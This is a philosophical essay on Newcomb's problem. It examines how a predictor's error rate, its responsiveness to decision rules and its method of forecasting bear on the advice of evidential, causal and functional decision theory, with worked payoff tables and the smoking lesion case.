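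Another predictor might read the rule correctly 98% of the time and toss a fair coin otherwise. Half of the coin tosses give the right forecast by luck, so R is 0.98 + 0.01, or 0.99 again. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses a predictor of this kind. It has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1, and it reads the probability p with which the agent's policy one-boxes. It then forecasts one-boxing with probability

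p × (2α − 1) + 0.5 × (2 − 2α).

The predictor uses its reading with probability 2α − 1 and a coin flip with probability 2 − 2α. At α = 0.99, an agent that is certain to one-box has a 99% chance of a full box, and an agent that is certain to two-box has a 1% chance, just as with the random fault. With the usual prizes, a policy that one-boxes with probability p has an expected payoff of $11,000 + $979,000 × p, so the agent does best to one-box every time.

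The two predictors differ only in what *would* have happened on a particular occasion. If an agent one-boxed and found the million, the forecast was correct. With a random fault, this means that no fault occurred, so the predictor would have forecast two-boxing if the agent's rule had been to two-box. With the coin, there is about a 1% chance that the predictor never used its reading and was right by luck, in which case the box would have been full whatever the agent's rule. The expected values are the same for both predictors, so either kind of error can be represented in the graph as noise.

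### People the predictor always gets wrong

A third predictor is always right about 99% of people and always wrong about the other 1%, because of some trait they have. If the trait is equally common among one-boxers and two-boxers, this predictor's record looks just like that of one with a random fault. The equation is also the same, except that ε is now a fact about the agent.

Repeated trials would reveal the difference. If an experimenter ran the game ten times with each person and erased their memory after each round, a random fault would spoil all ten forecasts for about one person in 10²⁰. The third predictor would get all ten wrong for one person in 100.

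An agent with no idea whether it has the trait can treat the error as noise and use R = 0.99. If it knows that it has the trait, it expects nothing from one-boxing and $1,001,000 from two-boxing, so under both EDT and FDT it should take both boxes. If it knows that it lacks the trait, it expects $1,000,000 from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing.

Most agents would be somewhere in between, suspecting that they are hard to read, but only a strong suspicion should change their choice. An EDT agent that starts with a 1% probability of being in the misread group should keep one-boxing until that probability rises to 49.95%. Reaching that level would take evidence about 99 times as likely for people in the group as for people outside it. A general feeling of being unusual is far too weak, since many predictable people have it too.

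A high R also limits how badly the predictor can do with any large group. At R = 0.99, it must be right at least 90% of the time about a group that makes up a tenth of all participants, even if all its mistakes fall on that group. Its accuracy can fall below .5005 only within a group that contains no more than about 2% of participants. At R = 0.9, that limit is about 20%.

Neal changes the story of Cassandra and the philosophy student to show how such a doubt could be reasonable. The student has now just arrived from a career in military intelligence and hasn't heard what her classmates think about the boxes. She can no longer work out what Cassandra predicted. But Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without any skill at predicting former intelligence officers, so the student may doubt that the 99% applies to her. Similarly, a participant who hits on a clever and unusual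 argument for two-boxing while deliberating may doubt that the predictor foresaw it.

Neal works through a simplified model with R = 0.7 to see how much private knowledge should matter. The predictor sorts participants into two groups of equal size, and each participant also knows whether they have a trait that the predictor does not use. At first, participants know only the size of each category and the predictor's overall accuracy, not how common one-boxing is in any combination of group and trait.

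| Share of participants who are like the agent in the private trait | Probability the agent should give to a correct prediction |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.700 |
| 80% | about 0.735 |
| 60% | about 0.725 |
| 40% | about 0.662 |
| 20% | about 0.562 |

The figures are the same, to within sampling error, whether the agent one-boxes or two-boxes. An agent in the minority should trust the predictor less, because most of the predictor's record comes from the majority. An EDT agent in the 20% minority still one-boxes, since 0.562 is above the threshold of 0.5005. In this model, the discount on R for being unusual is far too small to justify a different choice when the prizes are a thousand and a million. Justifying one would take more specific evidence about how the predictor treats people like the agent.

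### When the agent tosses the coin

The predictor may also identify an agent's plan perfectly and still make wrong forecasts, because the agent chooses by tossing a coin whose outcome nobody can foresee. Neal's randomising participants are an example. The expected results for 1,000 of them are as follows:

| | Participants who one-box | Participants who two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to one-box with probability 0.8 | 400, all forecast correctly | 100, all forecast wrongly |
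| Plan to one-box with probability 0.2 | 100, all forecast wrongly | 400, all forecast correctly |

The predictor would have the same 80% record if no participant tossed a coin and a random fault reversed a fifth of its forecasts. But the equations for the coin-tossers are different:

Prediction := the likelier choice under the agent's plan

Choice := g(Plan, ε)

The prediction has no error term. All the noise is in the choice, so the noise can't be independent of the choice. A participant who knows her own plan also knows which choice would make the prediction wrong.

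Before her coin lands, someone who plans to one-box with probability 0.8 can still agree with the published figure. The prediction is certain to be right if she one-boxes and wrong if she two-boxes, so its overall probability of being right is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Neal therefore considers a weaker condition for agents who may randomise, which requires only that this overall probability equal R. This condition is not enough for the standard EDT calculation, which needs the probability of a correct prediction given each choice, and for her those probabilities are 1 and 0 rather than 0.8 for both.

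Moving the noise to the prediction would also give the wrong value for each plan. If a random fault reversed a fifth of the forecasts, a settled plan to one-box would be worth $800,000 and a settled plan to two-box $201,000. In the example, however, a plan to one-box with probability 0.8 guarantees a full box and is worth $1,000,200, while a plan to two-box with probability 0.8 guarantees an empty box and is worth $800. The forecast therefore follows the agent's plan much more closely than one would expect from an R of 0.8.

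An agent could exploit this predictor by one-boxing with a probability just above one half. The predictor would still fill the box, and the agent's expected payoff would be almost $1,000,500. Nozick ruled this out by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds this restriction unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms.

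He also describes Scott Aaronson's suggestion that the predictor fill the box with the same probability that the agent will one-box. EDT then recommends one-boxing with probability 1 and CDT recommends two-boxing with probability 1, so the original conflict returns. But the success rate can fall to one half, even though the predictor reads every plan perfectly. The predictor in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* behaves the same way at α = 1. If an agent one-boxes with probability 0.8 and the predictor makes an independent draw with the same probability, the two match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). So α measures how well the predictor reads the policy, and equals R only for agents that don't randomise.

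Whether a coin counts as noise depends on what the predictor can foresee. In an example from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper on FDT, Death forecasts which of two cities an agent will be in and waits there. The agent values its life at $1,000 and dies if it goes to the city that Death forecast. Tossing a mental coin won't help the agent if Death can foresee the result, however random it seems to the agent. But the agent can buy an indeterministic coin for $1, which gives it an even chance of survival. The graph should represent the mental coin as an input to Death's forecast and the indeterministic coin as noise in the agent's choice.

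Under CDT, the agent shouldn't buy the coin. The coin is worth $499 by CDT's calculation, while going straight to one of the cities is always worth at least $500, because Death's location is already fixed. *Cheating Death in Damascus* treats this as a strong objection to CDT, since an agent that doesn't buy the coin is certain to die.

Noise in the choice can also cause problems for EDT, even without a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it would have done, and the agent then needs a $1,000 check-up. An EDT agent that believes it almost always takes the $1 will see taking the $100 as evidence that a ray has hit it, so it takes the $1. CDT and FDT agents take the $100, because neither the act nor the rule behind it affects whether a ray strikes.

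### The error rate in the FDT papers

The two FDT papers represent the predictor's error rate differently. Yudkowsky and Soares give accuracy a node of its own in their probability model. The node is called ACCURATE, and it takes the value "accurate" with probability 0.99 and "inaccurate" with probability 0.01. The prediction is then a deterministic function of this node and the agent's predisposition. It matches the predisposition if the node is "accurate" and reverses it otherwise, so this is the random fault again. (The paper prints $999,000 as the EDT value of one-boxing, apparently a slip for the $990,000 that follows from these probabilities.)

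Yudkowsky and Soares reuse the same probabilities for the smoking lesion by changing the labels. ACCURATE becomes LUCK, which determines whether cancer follows the lesion in the usual way. FDT distinguishes a predictor from a disease by drawing an arrow from the output of the decision rule to the prediction but not to the cancer. A separate accuracy node doesn't distinguish them, because the lesion has an equivalent node even though it doesn't forecast anything.

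The ACCURATE node represents the predictor's mistakes but not randomness in the agent. In the basic model, the act and the predisposition always agree. Yudkowsky and Soares say their results still hold if the two are strongly but imperfectly correlated. That is true for an agent that doesn't know its predisposition. If the act departs from the predisposition 1% of the time, independently of the predictor's errors, R falls to about 0.98 and EDT still recommends one-boxing. But an EDT agent that knows its predisposition learns nothing about the forecast from its own act, so it two-boxes.

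*Cheating Death in Damascus* has no accuracy node. Its graph of Newcomb's problem contains the output of the agent's algorithm, the act, the prediction, the opaque box and the payoff. The 99% accuracy figure appears only in the description of the predictor. To include the error rate in the graph, one has to attach it to the arrow from the algorithm to the prediction, by specifying that each output leads to the matching prediction with probability 0.99. This gives the same expected values as a separate node with the same error rate, but a separate node makes the independence assumption visible, so readers can ask whether anything should have an arrow into that node.

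The error rate is harder to interpret when the predictor runs an imperfect copy of the agent. *Cheating Death in Damascus* holds that the outputs of the agent's algorithm and a decent approximation of it should still vary together, but concedes that this requires a theory of similarity between algorithms that nobody has yet worked out. If the copy is deterministic, any mistake it makes will recur whenever it runs on the same agent in the same situation, so it is more like the predictor that always misreads 1% of people than one with a random fault. The agent may still give a 1% probability to a wrong forecast, but this probability reflects the agent's ignorance of how the copy differs from it.

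A model can also represent accuracy as an effect of the prediction and the choice. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) describes an "imperfect Newcomb" problem with a sure prize of $1 and a large prize of $10. Its program draws the prediction and the choice independently, each with even odds. It then labels the pair "true" with probability 4/5 if they match and 1/5 if they don't, and keeps only the pairs labelled "true". Among those pairs, the prediction is right 80% of the time. One-boxing is worth $8 on average and two-boxing $3, compared with $10 and $1 for a perfect predictor.

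These are the values an EDT agent would calculate, but the program does not describe how a predictor works. The prediction and the choice agree only because the program discards most of the pairs that don't match. The label depends on both, so it can't be an independent input to the prediction. In the model with the ACCURATE node, accuracy can be an independent input only because the agent always acts on its predisposition. If the agent could act against its predisposition, the predictor might read the predisposition correctly and still make a wrong prediction.

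### When the noise model is sound

An error term on the prediction is a sound model if the errors arise in the predictor's reading or forecasting and would be equally common under any decision rule the agent might adopt. The agent must also have no evidence about whether the predictor has misread it. Finally, the agent must either act on its rule without unforeseeable randomness or not know its rule well enough to tell which choice would be out of character. An agent that meets these conditions can use the published R in the EDT and FDT calculations.

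If a condition fails, the graph needs more detail. A trait that makes some people hard to predict should have its own node, with an arrow to the prediction. The agent should then replace R with the probability of a correct forecast given what it knows about the trait. If the agent tosses a coin whose outcome the predictor can't foresee, that outcome belongs in the equation for the choice.

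## Does it matter how the predictor achieves its accuracy?

R measures how often a predictor is right about people who follow their existing decision rules, not what it would forecast if they followed different ones. Two predictors with the same R can differ completely in those forecasts, and the forecasts determine which rule earns more money.

### Responsiveness

Sjölander builds this difference into a structural model of Newcomb's problem. He writes x for the small prize, z for the large one, D for the agent's decision theory and G for the other facts about the agent that the predictor uses. The act A is 1 if the agent two-boxes and 0 if it one-boxes. The prediction Y is 1 if the predictor forecasts two-boxing and 0 if it forecasts one-boxing. Two of his equations matter most here:

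Y := f(G, D, ε)

U := xA + z(1 − Y)

The D in the first equation stands for an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. Sjölander includes it because a predictor may observe things that depend on how an agent makes decisions, such as eye movements, body language or neural activity. If the predictor observes only things like age, sex and education, the arrow disappears. Neither version has an arrow from the act to the prediction.

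Comparing decision theories also requires a common standard, because the formulas in EDT and CDT rank acts, not theories. Sjölander therefore imagines a policy-maker who can make a whole population follow one theory, perhaps through education, and who wants the highest average payoff. He assumes that agents have correct beliefs about the population they belong to. Everyone then two-boxes if the population follows CDT, whereas everyone one-boxes if it follows EDT and the predictor is accurate enough.

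He then defines

Δ = P(Y = 1 | do(D = CDT)) − P(Y = 1 | do(D = EDT)).

This is the predictor's *responsiveness*. It measures how much more often the predictor would forecast two-boxing if the policy-maker switched everyone from EDT to CDT. The average payoffs are

CDT population: x + z × (1 − P(Y = 1 | do(D = CDT)))

EDT population: z × (1 − P(Y = 1 | do(D = EDT)))

Subtracting the second from the first leaves x − zΔ. A CDT population therefore earns more if and only if Δ is below x/z, which is 0.001 for the usual prizes. Every CDT agent collects an extra $1,000, but a net fraction Δ of them miss the $1,000,000 they would have received under EDT.

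A more general theorem in the same paper explains why Newcomb's problem is unusual. If agents have correct beliefs and their decision theory affects their payoff only through their act, a CDT population does at least as well as an EDT population. Under these conditions, everyone who follows EDT performs the same act, and CDT selects the act with the best average effect. The theorem doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem when Δ is above zero, because the decision theory then also affects the payoff through the prediction.

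Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats theories alike if they recommend the same act. On that assumption, the comparison also covers other theories, and any theory that makes everyone one-box earns what EDT earns. Under his own proposal, personal decision theory, agents should maximise their own payoff instead of a population average. The theory recommends two-boxing here, so it earns what CDT earns.

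Take the predictor whose only errors come from a 1% random fault. It forecasts two-boxing for 99% of a CDT population and 1% of an EDT population, so Δ is 0.98. For any predictor with symmetric random errors of this kind,

Δ = R − (1 − R) = 2R − 1.

One-boxing earns more if 2R − 1 > 0.001, or R > 0.5005. The standard EDT calculation gives the same threshold because it also compares a difference in forecasts with x/z. An EDT agent uses the difference it would *observe* between people who two-box and people who one-box, while the policy-maker needs the difference that changing people's rules would *produce*. The two are equal when a random fault in reading the rule causes all the errors, but they can be very far apart for other predictors.

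Sjölander extends the analysis to rules that two-box with some probability p. Let q(p) be the chance that the predictor forecasts two-boxing for such a rule. If the best p lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies dq/dp = x/z. At that p, a further small increase would lose as much on average in missed millions as it gains in extra thousands. Suppose q(p) = p², so the predictor hardly notices a slight tendency to two-box. The best rule then two-boxes with probability 1/2,000 and earns an average of 25 cents more per game than always one-boxing.

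### The same record with no responsiveness

A predictor can reach a high R without learning anything about the agent's decision rule. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, in which case a predictor could base its predictions on nationality alone.

Suppose half the population is Scottish and half English, 99% of Scots one-box, and 99% of the English two-box. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for every Scot and two-boxing for every English person, so R is 0.99 for both choices. If a policy-maker teaches everyone CDT, the predictor still fills the Scots' boxes and leaves the English people's boxes empty, so Δ is zero.

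| | Reads the rule, with 1% random errors | Looks at nationality |
|---|---|---|
| R before anyone changes their rule | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Δ | 0.98 | 0 |
| Average payoff if everyone one-boxes | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Average payoff if everyone two-boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Success rate once everyone has the same rule | 99% | 50% |

No record of past games would distinguish these predictors. But to earn the most, a population should one-box when facing the first and two-box when facing the second.

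The EDT agents in Sjölander's model use averages for the whole population. But a Scot who knows how the predictor works can figure out what is in her box before choosing, like the philosophy student facing Cassandra, so even under EDT she should take both boxes. EDT and CDT differ on the nationality predictor only if the agent doesn't know her group or what the predictor forecasts for it.

Neal describes how someone could build such a predictor with current methods while keeping participants ignorant enough for the two theories to disagree. His predictor sorts people into 16 categories by whether they were born in North America, have ever taken a philosophy course, are shorter than 180 cm, and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. These traits need not cause the choice. Height probably has little direct influence on it but is correlated with sex, which might have some.

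In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% one-box. A predictor that forecasts the more common choice in each category would be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make these rates equal, it has to randomise, forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for about 14% of people in the larger one. This gives an R of 0.77 for both choices.

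Forecasts made this way can look odd. Suppose 90% of people belong to a category in which nobody one-boxes, and 40% of the remaining 10% do. The highest success rate the predictor can achieve equally for one-boxers and two-boxers is about 0.94. To reach it, the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 94% of the smaller category, even though most people in that category two-box.

The predictor also has to find out how people in each category choose when real money is at stake. Neal proposes doing this by deception. The experimenter tells a sample of people that a predictor with a certain R has already examined them, supports this with faked evidence, and watches what they choose. If a predictor using the resulting data couldn't reach the claimed R, the experimenter tries again with a lower claim. Once the claimed and actual R match, the experimenter can truthfully tell later participants the predictor's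 R.

Neal also discusses an experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992, which shows that people will accept such claims. They told 40 participants that a program from MIT had analysed their earlier choices and predicted what they would do next. They also said that 92% of people who took only the second box had found the large prize in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. No such program existed. Sixty-five percent of the participants took one box. The stakes were only about a dollar, so this is weak evidence about what people would do for a million. However, Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on the participants' earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using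 the same 40 people.

Neal also needs participants who can't work out the forecast for themselves. If the categories use brain volume or gene variants, a participant may not know which one she is in, so her choice is evidence about her category. Even if she knows her category, she may not know how other people in it choose. Her own choice is then a sample of one, which should make her somewhat more confident that others in her category choose the same way.

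This explains how a choice can be good evidence about the box when Δ is zero. But Δ need not be zero for a predictor that uses statistics, and with the usual prizes, one-boxing earns the population more whenever Δ exceeds 0.001. Suppose the predictor bases its forecasts on whether people have taken a philosophy course, and a person's way of making decisions affects whether they take one. If changing everyone's rule from one-boxing to two-boxing early enough would, on balance, move one person in 500 from a one-boxing forecast to a two-boxing forecast, Δ is 0.002. The population would then earn $1,000 more per person by one-boxing, even though the predictor is barely responsive.

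### The same prediction for everyone

Neal also describes an *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everybody. It estimates the share of potential participants who would one-box. It fills every opaque box if the share is above one half and leaves them all empty if the share is below. Participants are told a number R and know that the share is either R or 1 − R, but not which.

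Let R be 0.9. Like Levi's blanket predictor, this one has a 90% success rate only because most people make the same choice. A participant who starts out thinking the two possible shares equally likely can still treat her choice as evidence:

P(full box | she one-boxes) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

By the same reasoning, her box is empty with probability 0.9 if she two-boxes. EDT therefore assigns expected values of $900,000 to one-boxing and $101,000 to two-boxing, the same values as with a predictor that examines her personally.

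Neal thinks she should take both boxes, and he hopes this will be easier to see when there is no personal prediction. He argues that two supposed parallels to Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and the decision whether to vote in a large election, are closer to this version than to the original.

The payoffs partly support him. All the opaque boxes in a given population are alike, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers from the same population. One-boxers are richer on average only if we combine populations. This is because a larger share of them come from populations with full boxes, not because they left the $1,000 behind. Suppose half of all populations contain 90% one-boxers and half contain 10%, and all are the same size. Nine in ten one-boxers then come from populations with full boxes, so one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000.

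If a policy-maker teaches everyone to one-box before the predictor estimates the share, however, every box will be full, and if she teaches everyone to two-box, every box will be empty. Δ is therefore 1 for a change in everyone's rule. It is practically zero for a change in one participant's rule, since one person would matter only if the population were almost evenly split.

This difference doesn't arise in Sjölander's model, where agents act independently and nobody's rule affects the prediction about anyone else. He leaves interactions between agents to future research. But the difference does affect the nationality predictor. The calculation that gave a Δ of zero assumed that the predictor kept using old data about Scots. If it surveyed people again after the policy-maker had taught everyone CDT, it would forecast two-boxing for everyone. So a value for Δ is incomplete without a statement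 of whose rules change and whether they change before the predictor collects its data.

### The smoking lesion as an argument for two-boxing

Neal supports two-boxing against a category predictor by comparing the problem with the smoking lesion case. Hardly anyone thinks that a person in that case who knows smoking is harmless should give it up, and even Ahmed, who defends EDT, agrees that she should smoke.

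Defenders of EDT usually explain this with the "tickle defence". The lesion makes people smoke by giving them a desire, or tickle, for cigarettes. A person who notices the desire already has evidence of the lesion. Smoking gives her no further evidence of it, so EDT allows her to smoke.

Neal doubts that this is the real reason people think she should smoke. He changes the story to remove the tickle. Everybody wants to smoke equally strongly and knows that smoking doesn't cause cancer. The lesion makes people more likely to follow a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. A person has no revealing desire to notice, and her decision is the first sign that she has the lesion. EDT now appears to recommend abstaining, while CDT still recommends smoking.

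Ahmed thinks it absurd that the lesion could cause smoking by affecting whether people follow EDT or CDT. If it causes smoking, he argues, it must also do so among people who have never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT give those people the same advice, so the lesion must affect them in some other way. Neal replies that one can just as easily imagine a world where everyone knows about the correlation. Ellery Eells objects that a common cause can't affect which rule a *rational* person uses. This assumes that everyone has correctly settled which decision theory is right, and Neal points out that people have thought carefully about Newcomb's problem for decades and continued to make mistakes.

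In the revised story, Neal still thinks a person should smoke. He asks us to imagine that people who make good decisions get cancer more often than people who make bad ones, perhaps because some gene affects both. Few of us would expect to avoid cancer by deciding badly on purpose. He admits that this judgement is intuitive and that a defender of EDT might disagree. He is also less sure than in the ordinary case that people who abstain "could have done better", because most of them lack the lesion that would have led them to reason as smokers do.

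Ahmed stipulates that in the lesion problem, smoking and cancer are no longer correlated once we hold fixed whether the person has the lesion. In Neal's version, an EDT agent therefore abstains before it knows whether it has the lesion, but smokes after a test has told it, whatever the result. Critics find this strange because an agent that knows it will want to smoke after either result seems to have no reason to wait for the test. Nozick made a similar point about the boxes in Newcomb's problem by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque one and will want the agent to take both, whatever she sees.

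A defender of EDT can answer that the agent's evidence has changed. Before the test, abstaining is evidence that the agent doesn't have the lesion. After the test it no longer is, so abstaining only deprives the agent of a pleasure. This answer makes EDT's advice consistent, but it doesn't justify what the critics object to, which is giving up a pleasure for good news that abstaining does nothing to bring about.

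The lesion argument applies most clearly to predictors with a Δ of zero. In Neal's version, the lesion affects the decision rule and the risk of cancer, but the rule doesn't affect the risk. Similarly, nationality affects people's decision rules and the nationality predictor's forecasts, but their rules don't affect its forecasts. Anyone who would smoke in Neal's story therefore has good reason to take both boxes from the nationality predictor.

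The parallel with the smoking case is weaker when the predictor measures something that depends on the agent's decision rule, as a brain scan might. For the cases to match, the risk of cancer would have to depend partly on a person's decision rule. Neal would still take both boxes if the predictor used statistics about brain measurements, because the agent can't change the measurements by the time it chooses. Sjölander's policy-maker would prefer a population of one-boxers once Δ exceeded 0.001. They disagree because Neal evaluates an act after the prediction, while the policy-maker chooses a rule before it.

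### Does FDT's advice change too abruptly?

FDT distinguishes between predictors by how they work, and MacAskill raises two objections to this. The first is that an FDT agent will two-box in most Newcomb problems, even though Yudkowsky and Soares motivate the theory partly by the appeal of one-boxing. A predictor might rely on the agent's nationality or past behaviour, or it might paint the transparent box green, knowing that this is the agent's favourite colour and that the agent will struggle not to pick it up. None of these methods involves running the agent's algorithm, so an FDT agent would treat the link between prediction and choice as a "mere statistical correlation" and take both boxes. MacAskill doesn't think the original case for one-boxing depended on whether the predictor used a simulation.

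Several commenters on MacAskill's essay agreed that FDT two-boxes against the nationality predictor but thought it was right to do so. One of them, who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, proposed asking whether the predictor uses features that the agent can control. If it does, the agent should one-box to make a full box more likely, but if it looks only at nationality, the agent may as well take the $1,000. On this view, a simulation is just one realistic way to make the prediction depend on the decision. This amounts to checking whether Δ is above zero, though with the usual prizes Δ would need to be above 0.001.

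MacAskill's second objection is that FDT's advice will change abruptly where nothing important has changed. He imagines a physical process S, similar to the lesion, that tends to make people one-box and also puts money in the opaque box. FDT recommends two-boxing, because S isn't a predictor. Now suppose that another agent puts in the money instead, after examining S and seeing that it will make the person one-box. MacAskill expects FDT to recommend one-boxing here. But the agent might barely understand what it is doing, or S might become more complicated by tiny steps until it resembled a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing.

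The commenter who proposed the test of control rejects the first step. In the simplest graph, S comes before the agent's decision whether or not another agent looks at it, so FDT should two-box in both cases. Calculating Δ supports this if the second agent uses S as a simple indicator, like a chart that pairs a gene with a choice, because a different decision rule wouldn't change what the chart predicts. But if the second agent works out what this particular person would decide *given* S, a different rule could lead to a different forecast, and Δ may be well above zero. Δ therefore depends on what the second agent calculates, not on whether an agent is involved.

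According to other replies, sudden changes in advice are harmless. Someone choosing between two hotels will switch when a tiny change in price makes the other one cheaper. Someone deciding whether to buy insurance will go from declining it to buying it at some exact level of risk. Any theory that recommends the option with the highest value will change its advice abruptly when a different option becomes the best, even if the values themselves change smoothly.

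Suppose a predictor in the box problem reads the agent's rule in a fraction s of games, with 1% random errors, and looks at nationality in the rest. If the population is half Scottish and half English, as before, R is 0.99 for every value of s, while Δ is 0.98 × s.

| Share of games in which the predictor reads the rule | Δ | Average gain from one-boxing instead of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −$1,000 |
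| 0.1% | 0.00098 | −$20 |
| 0.11% | 0.001078 | $78 |
| 1% | 0.0098 | $8,800 |
| 10% | 0.098 | $97,000 |
| 100% | 0.98 | $979,000 |

The best rule changes when the share of games in which the predictor reads the agent's rule crosses about 0.102%. Near that point, following the wrong rule costs the agent only a few dollars on average, so a sudden change in the advice there is not implausible.

This answers MacAskill only if Δ increases gradually. It does in the table, because the predictor there mixes two well-understood methods, but in MacAskill's own series of cases a single process slowly becomes more like the agent's algorithm. If under FDT such a process either runs the algorithm or doesn't, Δ will jump from zero to a large number. The gain from one-boxing will jump with it, instead of rising gradually like the price of a hotel room. To avoid this, FDT needs an account of how much a prediction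 depends on the agent's algorithm when the process that produces it only partly resembles that algorithm.

### Does Δ have a definite value?

How the predictor achieves its accuracy matters for an updateless CDT agent. Assigning decision rules to agents at random would in principle measure Δ for any predictor, including one that works like a rough simulation. But no such experiment would measure how the prediction would differ if the agent's decision function had a different output *everywhere*, which is what FDT requires.

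How the predictor achieves its accuracy can matter a lot, as a comment on the nationality example shows. Suppose that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that it partly explains why one particular Scot two-boxes. If she imagines deciding differently, perhaps she should imagine the other readers doing so too, since they share her reason. The commenter adds that changing the decisions of 10% of Scots might not be enough to alter the prediction.

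Whether it is enough depends on the predictor. Suppose 95% of Scots two-box, and the figure would fall to 85% if all the readers of the tale switched to one-boxing. A predictor that forecasts the majority choice would still forecast two-boxing, so Δ would be zero. A predictor that forecasts two-boxing with a probability equal to the share of Scots who two-box would have a Δ of 0.1. One-boxing would then bring her an extra $100,000 on average at a cost of $1,000. But if only her rule changed, Δ would be practically zero for both predictors. So the right answer depends on whether the other readers' decisions count as outputs of her rule, which we can't determine from her physical influence on the predictor.

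MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. If the sign means "negative" abroad too, the calculators run different algorithms. If it means "positive" there, they run the same algorithm and write the answers differently. He thinks nothing about the machines themselves determines which description is correct. Whether a simulator has run the agent's algorithm would then depend on how someone interprets its output.

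One commenter replied that it doesn't matter if the agent outputs "two-box" and the simulator outputs "deux boîtes", because the two processes have the same structure and the agent can compare the results of each pair of matching outputs. This is a good answer to the calculator example in Newcomb's problem, where we can tell which of the simulator's outputs counts as "one-box" by how it controls the money.

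It helps less with another problem MacAskill raises. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once, because there are many ways to match its states with steps of a calculation. Some part of the US economy might match the agent's algorithm. An FDT agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice, although the economy has nothing to do with the boxes. Another commenter, sympathetic to FDT, agreed that a satisfactory account of computation must rule this out and that finding one is a major obstacle.

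Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, has doubts about supposing that a function has an output other than its actual one. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he points out that when mathematicians suppose something false in a proof by contradiction, they accept everything that follows from it, and anything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, supposing that it recommends two-boxing would imply that the box is empty, that it is full and that it contains a round square, so Δ couldn't have a definite value on that supposition.

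One could try to prevent this by blocking some of the inferences, but Schwarz argues that the agent would then probably no longer have coherent probabilities. It would presumably remain certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they rule out, but in ordinary probability theory, whatever follows logically from a certainty must also be certain. Schwarz also asks whether, if the function had a different output for Newcomb's problem, its outputs for all other problems would stay the same. If they wouldn't, an agent might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

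Some defenders of FDT reply that CDT has a similar difficulty, since it also needs to be given a causal structure. A commenter on MacAskill's essay suggests that a robot that repeatedly plays against an exact copy of itself might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than that they run on separate computers. That is probably true if the robot learns only from its own moves, because the copy would always do the same. But as with the twins in the prisoner's dilemma, reprogramming one robot would leave the other unchanged, so an experiment would give a Δ of zero.

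Schwarz suggests that an agent could more simply suppose that they are *the kind of agent who* one-boxes. This is possible because such agents exist, and he doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares need an impossible supposition. The two suppositions lead to different choices in his Procreation case. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values his own existence. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. If he supposes only that he himself is a different kind of agent, his father's decision stays the same and he can remain childless.

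With this simpler supposition, Δ can still be 0.98 for a predictor that has examined the agent, so one-boxing can still be the better choice. Schwarz doesn't draw that conclusion, and he would build an agent that takes both boxes. The supposition also removes much of what is distinctive about FDT, because an agent that imagines only itself being different has no reason to expect a distant twin to cooperate when it does.

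## Is a perfect predictor a different case from a nearly perfect one?

If the predictor never makes a mistake (R = 1), everyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and everyone who takes both gets $1,000. The case for one-boxing looks hard to reject here, and a short argument, known here as the continuity argument, extends it to fallible predictors.

1. An agent should one-box if it is certain that the prediction is correct.
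2. A 0.1% chance of error can't change which choice is right.
3. So an agent should also one-box when R is 0.999.

Someone who is sure that two-boxing is right at R = 0.999 can reverse the argument, using the second premise to conclude that two-boxing is also right at R = 1. The second premise therefore rules out one-boxing at R = 1 while two-boxing at R = 0.999, but it doesn't support one choice over the other.

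The perfect predictor has had its own literature since the 1980s, including *Newcomb's perfect predictor*, by Hubin and Ross (1985), and Jordan Howard Sobel's *Infallible predictors* (1988). In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015), Ahmed grants that it is intuitively attractive to treat an infallible predictor differently from a fallible one, but argues that doing so is irrational and reflects a well-documented cognitive illusion. The certainty effect, in which people tend to value an increase from a 99% chance to a sure thing more than one from 50% to 51%, would fit that description.

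### What changes when R reaches 1

The expected values give no support to the mixed position.

| | R = 0.999 | R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| EDT value of one-boxing | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| EDT value of two-boxing | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT advantage of two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Under EDT, each option's expected value changes by $1,000, but the choice stays the same. Under CDT, neither the values nor the choice changes. Both theories therefore accept the second premise for the boxes but disagree about the first.

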